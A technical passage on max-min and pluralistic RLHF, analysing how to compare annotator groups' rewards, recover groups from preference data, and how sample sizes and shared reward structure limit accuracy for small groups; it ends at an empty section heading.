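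$$R_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_u^*}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_u^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_u^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm equals the group's reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the subtraction.

A developer could also compare groups by preference loss, as Group Robust Preference Optimization does, or by win rate, which Chakraborty and colleagues used to evaluate their models. A group's win rate is the probability that its members prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's.

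The table applies max-min, or its equivalent for losses and regrets, to each quantity. Every cell shows the expected rewards of groups 1 and 2 on the original scale. The last column is the case from the previous section in which responses d and e are worth 1 and 0.2 to group 1, but 0.10 and 0.15 to group 2. All cases use β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. The loss calculation assumes the groups compare every pair equally often.

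| Quantity compared | Original a, b, c | Group 2 plus 0.5 | Group 2 doubled | d and e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.558, 0.558 | 0.791, 0.291 | 0.737, 0.368 | 0.502, 0.131 |
| Gain over reference | 0.558, 0.558 | 0.558, 0.558 | 0.576, 0.555 | 0.600, 0.125 |
| Regret | 0.558, 0.558 | 0.558, 0.558 | 0.409, 0.708 | 0.970, 0.102 |
| Preference loss | 0.556, 0.556 | 0.556, 0.556 | 0.565, 0.558 | 0.600, 0.125 |
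| Win rate over reference | 0.539, 0.539 | 0.539, 0.539 | 0.542, 0.538 | 0.600, 0.125 |

All four alternatives solve the problem of the constants. They disagree most about d and e. Gain, preference loss and win rate all leave the reference policy unchanged, because with two responses and opposed groups, any change makes one group worse off. This is sensible if the reference policy treats the groups fairly, but otherwise it preserves the unfairness. For example, these criteria would keep the earlier reference policy that gave the large group 0.2 and the small group 0.8.

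Under the regret criterion, the policy gives response d 96% of the time, because group 1 would lose 0.8 in reward from e while group 2 would lose only 0.05 from d. This avoids the result under ordinary max-min, where group 1 gave up 16 times as much as group 2 gained. But the 0.05 is inferred from group 2 picking e over d 51% of the time, and it measures what group 2 would lose only if its members answer about as consistently as group 1's.

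Doubling group 2's rewards raises both the reward it gets and the reward it misses, so the doubling hurts the group when the developer compares rewards and helps it when the developer compares regrets. Small samples can have a similar effect, since the estimated reward differences for a group with few comparisons can easily be exaggerated (ten wins out of ten had no finite estimate). Minimising the largest regret would then favour that group for a reason unrelated to its stakes.

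The group with the largest preference loss may only be the noisiest. The loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, and a group that answers almost at random has a loss near log 2, or 0.69, even with the best possible prediction. Win rates stay between 0 and 1 and need no assumption about scale, but they measure only how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. They also vary less than rewards do, which is why the policy in the last row barely moves from the reference. A smaller β would correct that.

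Rescaling each group's rewards so that its worst response is worth 0 and its best is worth 1 would remove both the constant and the scale. But this assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, and the result depends on which responses the developer includes. Regret seems the better default when groups answer with similar consistency, while gain seems better when there is independent reason to accept the reference policy as a fair starting point. Measuring levels directly would require another kind of data, such as ratings against a described standard.

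Chidambaram and colleagues tested their regret method on simulated annotators from four countries, based on opinion polls, and on annotators with simulated personalities. On the poll data, the largest regret among the groups their algorithm inferred was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with Direct Preference Optimization on the pooled comparisons. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. The personality results cover four inferred groups, but the simulation contained only three personalities, so these results don't directly show how the worst-off personality fared.

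### Finding the groups

So far, the developer has known who belongs to which group. MaxMin-RLHF needs only the number of groups and a record of which annotator made each comparison. It finds the groups with a version of expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting with a reward model for each group, the algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that makes that person's choices most probable. It then refits each model to the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until convergence.

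Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on 60 simulated training users. In all three of their GPT-4 datasets, every user was in the right cluster after the fourth iteration. The task was fairly easy because the algorithm was given the correct number of groups, the groups were equal in size, with 30 users each, and their instructions contrasted sharply.

A small group is harder to recover than a large one. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare long and short answers ten times. Ten of them pick the long answer 10% of the time, and the other 990 pick it 80% of the time. Even if the algorithm starts with the correct reward models, it will assign anyone who picks the long answer four times or fewer to the small group. About 0.6% of the large group, or about six people, will do this by chance. They join a cluster with only ten real members, and the algorithm then fits the small group's next reward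 model partly to their comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a soft version of EM, which calculates each annotator's probability of belonging to each group and accounts for the groups' estimated sizes. In this example, only annotators who pick the long answer at most twice are more likely to belong to the small group than the large one. The expected number of outsiders falls from six to less than 0.1, although each real member now has a 7% chance of looking like a large-group member. The researchers acknowledge that soft EM still depends on where it starts and can stop at a poor solution. They start it from groups found by a simpler clustering method.

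### When the comparisons are anonymous

Both versions of EM rely on several choices from each person, but many datasets have only one per person or don't record who made which choice. Suppose everybody in one population is indifferent between a long and a short answer, while in another, half the people pick the long answer 90% of the time and half pick it 10% of the time. If each person chooses once, the long answer wins 50% of comparisons in both populations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to explain why single comparisons cannot show which response an egalitarian objective should prefer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers the related problem that apparent disagreement may come from lasting differences between people, from a forced choice between two answers that hides other possible answers, or from both.

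Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. If the noise in the two answers is independent, people give the same answer both times 50% of the time in the indifferent population and 82% of the time in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much rewards vary across a population. They also prove that no estimator in a broad class that covers most practical methods can do this consistently from anonymous data.

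The logistic function explains why one answer is not enough. With linear rewards, let z = ⟨δ, θ⟩ be a person's reward difference between two responses whose features differ by δ. The chance of choosing the first response is

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{4} - \frac{z^3}{48} + \cdots$$

After the ½, only odd powers of z appear. The average of single choices over a population therefore depends on the mean and other odd moments of z, but not on the average of z², which measures the spread. Multiplying the probabilities of two answers by the same person produces a z² term.

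Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. In their linear model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total welfare, but not to apply objectives that account for inequality. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people also grade the strength of their preference, identify the whole distribution of preferences. This is compatible with Shirali and colleagues' proof that nobody can learn even the average-reward ranking from anonymous comparisons, because the two papers make different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that rewards depend on known features, so comparisons of many different responses help estimate the same weights. Shirali and colleagues allow arbitrary rewards over as few as two responses. A response that wins 56% of comparisons may then be everyone's mild favourite, or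 the one that 10% of people found offensive in the earlier example.

Anonymous comparisons may not show which response is the compromise. Suppose people choose without noise, and half of them rank three responses a, c, b while the other half rank them b, c, a. Each response beats each other response half the time, and c is the compromise because nobody ranks it last. The results would be the same if half ranked them c, a, b and half b, a, c, but then a would be the compromise. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pairwise results only bound the share of people who rank each response first. In this example, the share who rank c first could be anywhere from zero to half.

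Another way to get more information is to show each person three responses and record the favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person identifies the distribution of θ in an unlimited population. The theorem requires the features to vary in every direction around zero, people's preferences to be independent of the responses they see, and the distribution of θ not to have very heavy tails. Identifying one person's θ from pairwise choices would take at least d comparisons with linearly independent feature differences, or 768 per annotator with the smallest GPT-2's features.

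Their personality experiment tests the advantage of three options over pairs. Two of the three simulated personalities had exactly opposite preferences and each made up 30% of users. Every user made one choice. With pairs, models trained with soft EM predicted the opposed groups' choices 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With three options, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both groups but fell slightly for the remaining group, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on a large amount of data with the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed groups. Although three options make the groups identifiable in theory, most of the accuracy gap to these models remained.

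On the poll data, each simulated annotator answered 32 questions. For every country, soft EM came within 2.5 percentage points of the models with true labels, but so did a single pooled model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding groups whose preferences conflict.

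## How the smallest group limits accuracy when reward models are separate

Even when a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to and has chosen a way to compare the groups' reward levels, each group's reward model still has sampling error because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, so the smallest groups usually have the least accurate reward models.

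### The error in one group's reward

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of a linear reward fitted by maximum likelihood. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a single population, and Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to each group separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂_u satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u}+\lambda B^2}$$

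C is a universal constant, B is an upper limit on the length of θ_u, and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible reward differences. If we ignore the constants, the logarithm and λ, the error is of order √(d/N_u).

The matrix Σ_u determines what counts as an error. If v_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and e = θ̂_u − θ_u, then

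$$\|e\|_{\Sigma_u}^2=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\langle v_i,e\rangle^2$$

So the norm is the root-mean-square error in the group's reward differences over the pairs that the group compared. Suppose the features include length and politeness, and a group only ever compared equally polite answers. An error in its weight for politeness adds nothing to this norm, however large it is. If training makes the policy more polite, nobody knows whether the group gains or loses. (The λ term does limit the error in such directions, but only to about B, which the analyst assumed at the start.)

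Zhu and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing the responses gives information only about the second weight. The first weight adds the same amount to both responses, like the unknown constant in the previous section. To deal with this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all features. The subtraction doesn't change the best policy for one group, but it can change the best policy for several groups because it moves their zero points. Subtracting the average features under the reference policy turns each reward into a gain over that policy.

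Suppose there are d = 100 features and N = 10,000 comparisons, 1% of them from a small group. Ignoring constants, the error is √(100/100) = 1 for the small group and √(100/9,900), or about 0.10, for the large group. An error of 1 is enough to make an indifferent group appear to prefer one response 73% of the time.

The real errors are larger. When choices are close to 50:50 and the sample is large, the standard theory of maximum likelihood gives a root-mean-square error of about 2√(d/N_u), which is 0.20 for the large group. The lemma has to cover more extreme choices as well, and its factor 1/γ is about 10 if reward differences can reach 2 and about 57 if they can reach 4. (The printed lemma evaluates the slope at LB, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector, although reward differences can reach 2LB. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use 2LB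 in a similar proof.)

The small group has too few comparisons for large-sample theory to apply, so the figure of 1 is not a reliable estimate of its error. If the group's 100 feature differences are linearly independent, the developer can choose θ_u to give the 100 pairs any reward differences. Maximum likelihood can then reproduce all 100 recorded choices, including those annotators made by chance, and the estimate grows without limit unless the developer caps its length.

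### From reward errors to the max-min policy

Let J_u(π) be group u's expected reward under policy π, and let Ĵ_u(π) be the same quantity calculated with θ̂_u. Let V(π) be the max-min value, which is the lowest J_u(π) minus the KL penalty, and let V̂(π) be its estimate. Let η be the largest difference between Ĵ_u(π) and J_u(π) across all groups and policies.

If no number in a list changes by more than η, the smallest number can't change by more than η either. The penalty is the same in V and V̂, so the two differ by at most η for every policy. With π* as the policy that maximises V and π̂ as the one that maximises V̂,

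$$V(\pi^*)\;\le\;\hat V(\pi^*)+\eta\;\le\;\hat V(\hat\pi)+\eta\;\le\;V(\hat\pi)+2\eta$$

A policy that is optimal for the estimated rewards therefore loses at most twice the largest value error of any group.

That value error depends on the group's comparisons in two ways, which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates:

$$|\hat J_u(\pi)-J_u(\pi)|\;\le\;\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]\big\|_{\Sigma_u^{-1}}\cdot\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}$$

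The first factor measures coverage and is large when the policy relies on features that the group rarely compared. For example, if politeness differs by 1 in only 4% of a group's comparisons, independently of the other features, the factor for one extra unit of politeness is 1/√0.04 = 5. The second factor is the error from the lemma. When coverage is similar across groups, the smallest group has the largest error and determines the guarantee. A larger group can determine it instead if that group's comparisons leave out features the policy relies on.

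To reach an accuracy of ε, every group needs about d/ε² comparisons, again ignoring constants. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 comparisons per group. If one group supplies only 1% of the data, the whole dataset must contain a million comparisons for that group to have enough. Ten groups of equal size would need 100,000 in total. Making the bound hold for all U groups at once adds little, since log(1/δ) only becomes log(U/δ).

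The inequality above gives a guarantee without requiring the developer to identify the worst-off group, so it needs no extra samples for that step. Mukherjee and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for SharedRep-RLHF that does include a separate term for identifying this group. The term grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap between the worst-off group and any other, measured by the entropy of the groups' own best policies. It becomes infinite as Δ approaches zero. But mistaking one group for another hardly matters when their expected rewards are nearly equal, and under the max-min policy they are often exactly equal.

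Objectives that weight groups by size depend much less on the small group. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, the error in the average reward is at most about 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.11, because the small group's error has a weight of only 1%. Under max-min, the group's dual weight replaces its share of the data, so the same error can count in full or not at all.

With only one group, the KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to errors. The exact formula for the alignment gap implies that a small reward error causes a loss of about the error's variance across responses divided by 2β, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Max-min usually loses this advantage because it balances groups against each other. In the earlier example with three responses and two groups with opposite favourites, both groups have an expected reward of 0.558 under the max-min policy. If group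 2's learned rewards are all too high by 0.1, its true expected reward falls to 0.507, and if they are too high by 0.01, it falls to 0.553. The loss is proportional to the error, so halving the loss takes about four times as many comparisons from group 2.

### Noise in the minimum

The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, because it tends to come from the group whose reward was most underestimated. Suppose two groups are equally well off under some policy, and the errors in their estimated rewards are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The lower estimate is then 0.40 below the true value on average, almost entirely because of the first group's noise.

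With more groups, the one with the noisiest estimate is also the most likely to look worst off. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth. The tenth group then has the lowest estimate 44% of the time, and each of the others does about 6% of the time.

These figures are for a fixed policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest estimated minimum, which favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. The max-min value a developer calculates at the end of training can therefore be too high or too low.

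The effect on the policy depends on whether the reward model overestimates or underestimates the small group's rewards. If group 2 is the small group in the three-response example, overestimating its rewards by 0.5 leaves it with 0.29 and group 1 with 0.79, as the added constant did in the previous section. Underestimating them by 0.5 reverses these figures, so the small group's lack of data harms the large group.

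Errors of this kind are as likely to help the small group as to harm it. Exaggerated reward differences, which are common in small samples, are more likely to harm the group than to help it, because they have the same harmful effect as unusually consistent answers.

### Pessimism

Sampling noise can produce a poor policy even when there is only one group. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. A single rarely compared response can cause this failure. Suppose a response has a reward 1 lower than the best response and appears in only one comparison, against the best. It wins that comparison 27% of the time and then has the highest estimated reward. The average loss is 0.27, and more comparisons between other pairs do not reduce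 it.

Pessimism guards against this by scoring each policy with the lowest reward that is consistent with the data. If f_u is the bound on the error from the lemma, and v is the reference vector that the developer subtracts from the features, the pessimistic score is

$$\hat J_u^{\,\text{pess}}(\pi)=\langle m(\pi),\hat\theta_u\rangle-f_u\,\|m(\pi)\|_{\Sigma_u^{-1}},\qquad m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v$$

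(This leaves out λ and the limit on the length of θ_u.) The deduction grows with the error bound and with the policy's distance from what the group has compared. In the single-comparison example, the deduction would be large for the rare response, so the policy would keep to the well-tested one.

With high probability, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value. This removes the last η from the chain of inequalities above, leaving only the error at π*. The comparisons then have to cover only the best policy's features, not those of every policy. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound of this type for the max-min objective. They assume that all groups supply the same number of comparisons, and note that when the numbers differ, the smallest one replaces the common number in the bound.

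In the max-min setting, pessimism can make the small group look worst off merely because it supplied few comparisons. If the coverage factor is 1 for both groups in the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, pessimism deducts about 1 from the small group's score and 0.10 from the large group's. In the three-response example, deducting 0.5 more from group 2 than from group 1 has the same result as underestimating group 2's rewards by 0.5, which left group 1 with 0.29. Unlike noise, which could push the policy either way, this deduction consistently favours the group with less data.

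The gap between groups also depends on the form of the deduction. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward equal to the estimated mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of a normal distribution over the possible rewards. The KL penalty therefore sets the strength of the pessimism, which needs no separate tuning. If σ² is d/N_u and β = 1, the deduction is 0.5 for the small group and about 0.005 for the large one. The small group's deduction is 99 times as large, compared with about 10 times when the deduction is proportional to the standard error.

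Pessimism has a different effect if the developer compares gains over the reference policy. Suppose a small group's data cannot rule out θ_u = 0, meaning the group may be indifferent between all responses. Its lowest plausible gain is then zero or less under every policy, and so is the minimum over groups. The reference policy has a gain of exactly zero and incurs no penalty, so it is the pessimistic max-min policy, whatever the other groups prefer. With f_u = 1, this happens unless the small group's estimated reward differences have a root mean square above 1. A single group with mild preferences and few comparisons could therefore block preference training for everyone.

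In the SharedRep-RLHF algorithm, Mukherjee and colleagues apply the same pessimistic deduction to every group for any given policy, based on the size and coverage of the whole dataset, so the deduction cannot change which group looks worst off. It is large enough to protect a small group only if the other groups' comparisons reduce the uncertainty about that group's reward.

### What it means to be statistically suboptimal

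A method that performs badly for small groups is suboptimal only if another method could do better on the same data. The exact definition applies to fixed group sizes N_1, ..., N_U and a class of problems, meaning a set of possible reward weights θ_1, ..., θ_U and ways the comparisons might arise. A method's worst-case loss is its largest expected shortfall from the best max-min value over all problems in the class. The method is statistically suboptimal for that class if another method, using the same data, has a worst-case loss that is smaller by a factor that grows without limit as the dimension or the sample size increases, so a fixed 20% reduction would not count.

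This kind of suboptimality is less serious than the flaw in a pooled reward, which more data cannot fix. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 groups in three clusters with different preferences, and increased the number of comparisons in the smaller groups from 150 to 3,000. Policies based on separate rewards for each group kept improving with more data, while those based on a pooled reward stayed well short of the best welfare, even when the pooling weighted every group equally.

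For a single group, the √(d/N_u) rate is the best possible up to constant factors. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study d items, each with its own quality score. They prove that, above a minimum sample size, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least order d/n in the lemma's norm. Maximum likelihood achieves this order. Zhu and colleagues extend the result from rewards to policies. For linear rewards, with more than six features and a sample larger than some multiple of d, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order √(d/n), which their pessimistic method achieves.

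The same limit applies to max-min training when the groups' rewards can be completely unrelated. Suppose every other group's rewards are so high that group u is worst off under any policy. The max-min value then depends only on θ_u, and the other groups' comparisons carry no information about it. This leaves the single-group problem with N_u comparisons, so no method can have a worst-case loss below the order of √(d/N_u). Any group could be in this position, including the smallest. Separate reward models with pessimism achieve this rate, so no method can improve on that rate for this class.

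Zhu and colleagues prove their lower bound only for rewards without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the loss in the three-response example still falls only as 1/√N_u when groups are tied, but the example does not show that the factor √d remains. Chakraborty and colleagues fit their rewards by maximum likelihood without a pessimistic correction, so their method could be suboptimal for a reason unrelated to separate reward models. However, the KL penalty gives some of the protection that a pessimistic correction would, because it keeps the policy close to responses that resemble the data.

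Separate reward models waste data only if the groups' rewards are related, so that one group's comparisons contain information about another's θ_u. Even then, having little data from the small group can still limit accuracy. For groups whose θ_u are combinations of K common components, Zhong and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(K/n) on the loss in Nash welfare, where n is the number of comparisons from each group. With K = 10 and n = 100, √(K/n) is about 0.32, compared with 1 for a separate model with 100 features.

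## Structure shared across groups and how much data it can save

The usual assumption about how the groups' rewards are related is that every group judges responses by the same few traits, and that groups differ only in the weight they give each one. In the linear case this means

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where B is a matrix with d rows and K columns that all groups share, and w_u is a list of K weights for group u. Each column of B combines the d features into one trait. In the school arithmetic experiment, the columns could stand for correctness, brevity and step-by-step explanation, with weights (0.2, 0.8, 0) for the majority and (0.2, 0, 0.8) for the minority. Mukherjee and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, while most other work allows any weights.

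With d = 100 features, U = 50 groups and K = 5 traits, separate models have Ud = 5,000 numbers to learn. The shared model has dK = 500 in B and KU = 250 in the weights, or 750 in total. (With unrestricted weights the true count is 725. Mixing the columns of B with any invertible 5-by-5 matrix, and undoing the mixing in the weights, leaves every θ_u unchanged. For the same reason, the columns that training finds need not match traits a person would recognise.)

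### When there are as many traits as groups

The saving disappears if K is at least U. For any reward weights θ_1, ..., θ_U, let column u of B be θ_u, fill any remaining columns with zeros, and let w_u have a 1 in position u and zeros elsewhere. Then B w_u = θ_u for every group, so the factorisation rules out no combination of rewards. The joint training loss is the sum of the groups' own losses, each of which depends only on that group's θ_u, so minimising it gives the same rewards as fitting each group separately. The weights in this construction are non-negative and sum to one, so the proof also covers Mukherjee and colleagues' version, provided the columns of B can have norms as large as those of the θ_u.

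The factorisation therefore saves no data for two groups when K is 2 or more. Both groups in the arithmetic experiment value correctness, but the model doesn't require their weights on correctness to be equal, or even require B to have a column for correctness. With K = 1, the factorisation restricts two groups far too much. Their θ_u must lie on one line, so the groups rank all responses either the same way or in exactly opposite orders (unless one of them is indifferent to everything). If the weights must also sum to one, both groups get the same reward, which is pooling.

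A penalty can connect the groups even when the number of columns does not. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) note that one column per group is always enough, and in part of their analysis they penalise large entries in B and the weights instead of limiting K. Such a penalty favours solutions in which the groups' θ_u are nearly parallel. It would help little in the arithmetic experiment, because the cosine of the angle between the two groups' θ_u is only 0.06 if the features for the three traits are unrelated and equally large. Stopping training early can also make a joint fit differ from separate ones, but then any saving depends on the training procedure rather than on the factorisation.

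### Two sources of error

When K is well below U, a small group's reward has two sources of error: the shared matrix B, which all the comparisons help to estimate, and the group's own weights, for which it has only its own comparisons. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared error is

$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|^2 \;\approx\; \frac{dK}{N}+\frac{K}{N_u}$$

Each term is roughly a number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons available to estimate them. If B were known exactly, the developer could replace each response's d features with its K trait scores and fit the group's reward by ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns.

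Suppose a dataset has N = 10,000 comparisons from the 50 groups, and a small group supplies N_u = 100 of them. Both terms are then 0.05, so the combined error is √(0.05 + 0.05), or about 0.32. With separate models, the small group's error is √(100/100) = 1, and the group would need 1,000 comparisons of its own to reduce it to 0.32.

For an error of 0.1, shared structure reduces the total from a million comparisons to 100,000, of which the small group supplies 1,000. If the small group supplied only 100, its error would not fall below about 0.22, however many comparisons the other groups supplied.

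The formula comes from multi-task learning, where each observation is usually a number rather than a choice between two responses. Du and colleagues prove it for an average new task, which here corresponds to an average group. A particular group can do worse. The error in B may be concentrated in one of the K directions, and a group whose preferences lie mostly in that direction can have up to K times the average squared error. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, prove a bound for any particular task, with dK²/N in place of dK/N. In the example, this raises the small group's error from 0.32 to 0.55. Since max-min depends on particular groups, the higher figure is safer to plan with.

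In the example, sharing beats separate models for K up to 9 even under the weaker bound, and for any K below 50 under the average-case formula. A group that already supplies half the data has much less to gain from sharing, because its comparisons play a large part in determining B.

Fitting B and the weights together is also computationally harder than fitting separate logistic regressions. The loss is no longer convex, because B and the weights are multiplied together, and Tripuraneni and colleagues note that finding the best solution to such problems is NP-hard in general. They prove that for regression, with enough data spread evenly over the tasks, every local minimum within a bounded region is close to the true B, so gradient descent should find a good solution. But the data required grows as K⁴ times the larger of d and U. In the example, that is at least 62,500 observations, ignoring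 constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee would not cover a dataset of 10,000.

### A taste that only one group has

All K traits can be learned only if the groups' weights together cover them. Tripuraneni and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the groups' weights use only K − 1 columns of B. The remaining column then affects no observation, so no amount of data can determine it. To exclude this case and milder versions of it, they measure how well the groups' weights cover all K directions. If every w_u has length 1, the measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of w_u w_uᵀ. It is at most 1/K, and it equals 1/K when the groups cover all directions equally. Du and colleagues assume a value of that order and also require at least 2K groups, so five traits would require at least ten groups.

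Group sizes affect this condition. When they are unequal, Tripuraneni and colleagues weight each group in the average by its share of the data. Write ν for the resulting smallest eigenvalue. For weights of length 1, their bound on the squared error in the directions B spans is then of order

$$\frac{d}{\nu^2 N}$$

With five traits covered equally, ν is 0.2 and the bound is 0.25. If only the group with 1% of the data has the fifth trait, and that group cares about nothing else, ν falls to 0.01 and the bound rises to 100. This squared error cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 100 is uninformative.

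The problem would remain even with a tighter bound. Suppose the other 49 groups care about only four traits, and their comparisons determine those four columns of B exactly. The fifth column appears in no other group's reward, so it can take whatever value fits the small group best. The small group's 100 comparisons must then determine four weights for the known traits and 96 numbers for the part of θ_u outside them. A separate model would also have 100 unknowns, so sharing saves nothing. This is another form of the proof for K ≥ U, because a spare column lets one group's θ_u take any value.

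The error in any trait depends on how many comparisons come from groups that care about it. If nine more groups of the same size shared the fifth trait, the ten groups would together supply 1,000 comparisons, and the error in that trait would be about √(100/1,000) = 0.32. This limits how far sharing can help max-min training. A group with unusual tastes is more likely to be worst off under a policy that suits everyone else, and it is also the group whose preferences the developer can learn least about from other groups' comparisons.

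The other groups' comparisons must also be varied enough. Du and colleagues assume that the other tasks' data vary in every direction in which the target task's data vary. For example, if the other groups never compared answers that differ in politeness, their comparisons would not show how politeness fits into the shared traits.

### Two groups that mostly agree

With two groups, a developer can assume instead that the groups differ in only a few features. Let group 1 be the large group and write θ_2 = θ_1 + δ, where only s of the d entries of δ are non-zero. The developer first fits θ_1 to the large group's comparisons. The developer then holds θ_1 fixed and fits δ to the small group's comparisons, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets most of those entries to exactly zero.

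The standard theory of sparse regression gives an error in δ of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{N_2}}$$

The factor log d arises because we don't know in advance which features differ. Suppose the large group supplies 9,900 comparisons and the small group 100, and that each trait in the arithmetic experiment is a single feature. The groups then differ in s = 2 features, brevity and explanation. The error in δ is √(2 × 4.6/100) = 0.30, the error in θ_1 is 0.10, and together they give about 0.32. The saving matches that from sharing five traits among 50 groups, but requires only two groups. Ignoring constants, the method beats a separate model if the groups differ in fewer than about 21 of the 100 features.

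However, the saving depends on how the network represents responses. In a language model's last layer, a difference in taste for brevity may depend slightly on each of hundreds of features. Rotating the feature space would preserve the assumption θ_u = B w_u but usually destroy sparsity. A developer could avoid this problem by adding features that measure particular traits, such as a length count or a correctness score. If these scores captured everything the groups cared about, the developer would not need to learn B. Three known traits and 100 comparisons would give an error of about √(3/100) = 0.17, regardless of the number of groups.

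The penalty also biases the small group's learned reward toward the large group's, because it sets differences smaller than about √(log d/N_2), or 0.21 in the example, to zero. Unlike the error from pooling, this bias shrinks as the small group supplies more comparisons.

### Proofs for preference data

Some regression methods do not carry over to comparisons. Tripuraneni and colleagues can estimate B from only a few observations per task if there are enough tasks. Their method weights each observation's features by the square of its outcome, because large outcomes occur more often when the features point along a trait that matters. If a comparison's outcome is coded as +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so the weighting provides no information about preferences.

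Two comparisons from the same group solve this. If the feature differences are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, the winner's features minus the loser's average to a multiple of θ_u. The outer product of two such differences from separate comparisons then averages to a multiple of θ_u θ_uᵀ, and summing over groups gives the directions that B spans. For the same reason, two answers per person made it possible to recover the spread of preferences from anonymous data.

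The main results on preferences use maximum likelihood, fitting B and all the weights jointly. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn a separate reward and policy for each person, though a group can take the person's place in their analysis. They also allow the shared part to be a neural network. For linear traits, and with equal amounts of data from everyone, their bound on the squared loss in each person's reward is of order

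$$\frac{K^2(d+U)}{N}+\frac{K}{N_u}$$

This has the same two parts as before, with an additional factor of K in the first and a term for learning all the weights at once. If the 50 groups each supplied 200 comparisons, the bound on the loss would be √(0.375 + 0.025) = 0.63, compared with √(100/200) = 0.71 for separate models.

Even this small advantage depends on ignoring constants. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the logistic function multiplies the shared part of Park and colleagues' bound by about 91, compared with about 10 in the bound for separate models. Their theorem therefore proves that sharing is better when there are enough features and groups, but not that it is better in a dataset of this size. They also show that a model for a new person can reuse the shared part of the existing model and learn only K weights, if that person's reward is a combination of the existing traits.

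Zhong and colleagues analyse the case closest to max-min training, in which all groups must share one policy. With n comparisons from each group, they prove that every group's squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(K^2+\frac{dK^2\log d}{U}+\log\frac{U}{\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires n to be much larger than d, which excludes a group with 100 comparisons and 100 features. By the time a group has enough data for the theorem to apply, a separate model is no longer hopeless. With n = 10d, for example, its error is about 0.32. The proof therefore shows sharing improving a usable reward model, and leaves open whether it can rescue a group with fewer comparisons than features. The logarithm matters as well. With 50 groups and 100 features, and constants set to 1, the bound is lower than the one for separate models only if K is 3 or less.

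Both papers prove lower bounds of order √(K/n), but their upper bounds are at least about K/√n for any number of groups. For K = 5 and n = 100, these expressions equal 0.22 and 0.50. Nobody has shown which bound is closer to the truth for this problem, and Zhong and colleagues connect the gap to an open problem in classical estimation.

Their bound on the policy's loss is the same for the max-min objective, the average reward and Nash welfare because it uses the largest error of any group in all three cases. They conclude that the choice of objective mainly affects whom the policy serves, not how hard the rewards are to learn. That is true of their upper bound, but the average reward is much less sensitive to one small group's error than max-min can be.

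In a simulation of 24 groups by Zhong and colleagues, joint fitting led to better policies than separate reward models at every sample size. The conditions favored joint fitting because even the smallest groups had more than six times as many comparisons as features, and each cluster of preferences contained eight groups, so no small group had preferences that no other group shared. Zhong and colleagues also describe a 2026 extension by Lee and colleagues, who replace fixed groups with continuous information about each user and study what happens when the data change after training.

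Park and colleagues also combine rewards into a single policy. In one limit, their method takes the minimum reward across people for each response and then averages, whereas max-min averages each group's rewards first and then takes the minimum. In the earlier example with three responses, if the compromise c is worth 0.4 to both groups, the minimum rewards for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 0.4. Without a KL penalty, their policy would always choose c and give both groups 0.4. A max-min policy would choose a and b equally often and give both groups an average of 0.5. A sample-size result for one objective therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

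### Sharing inside the reward model

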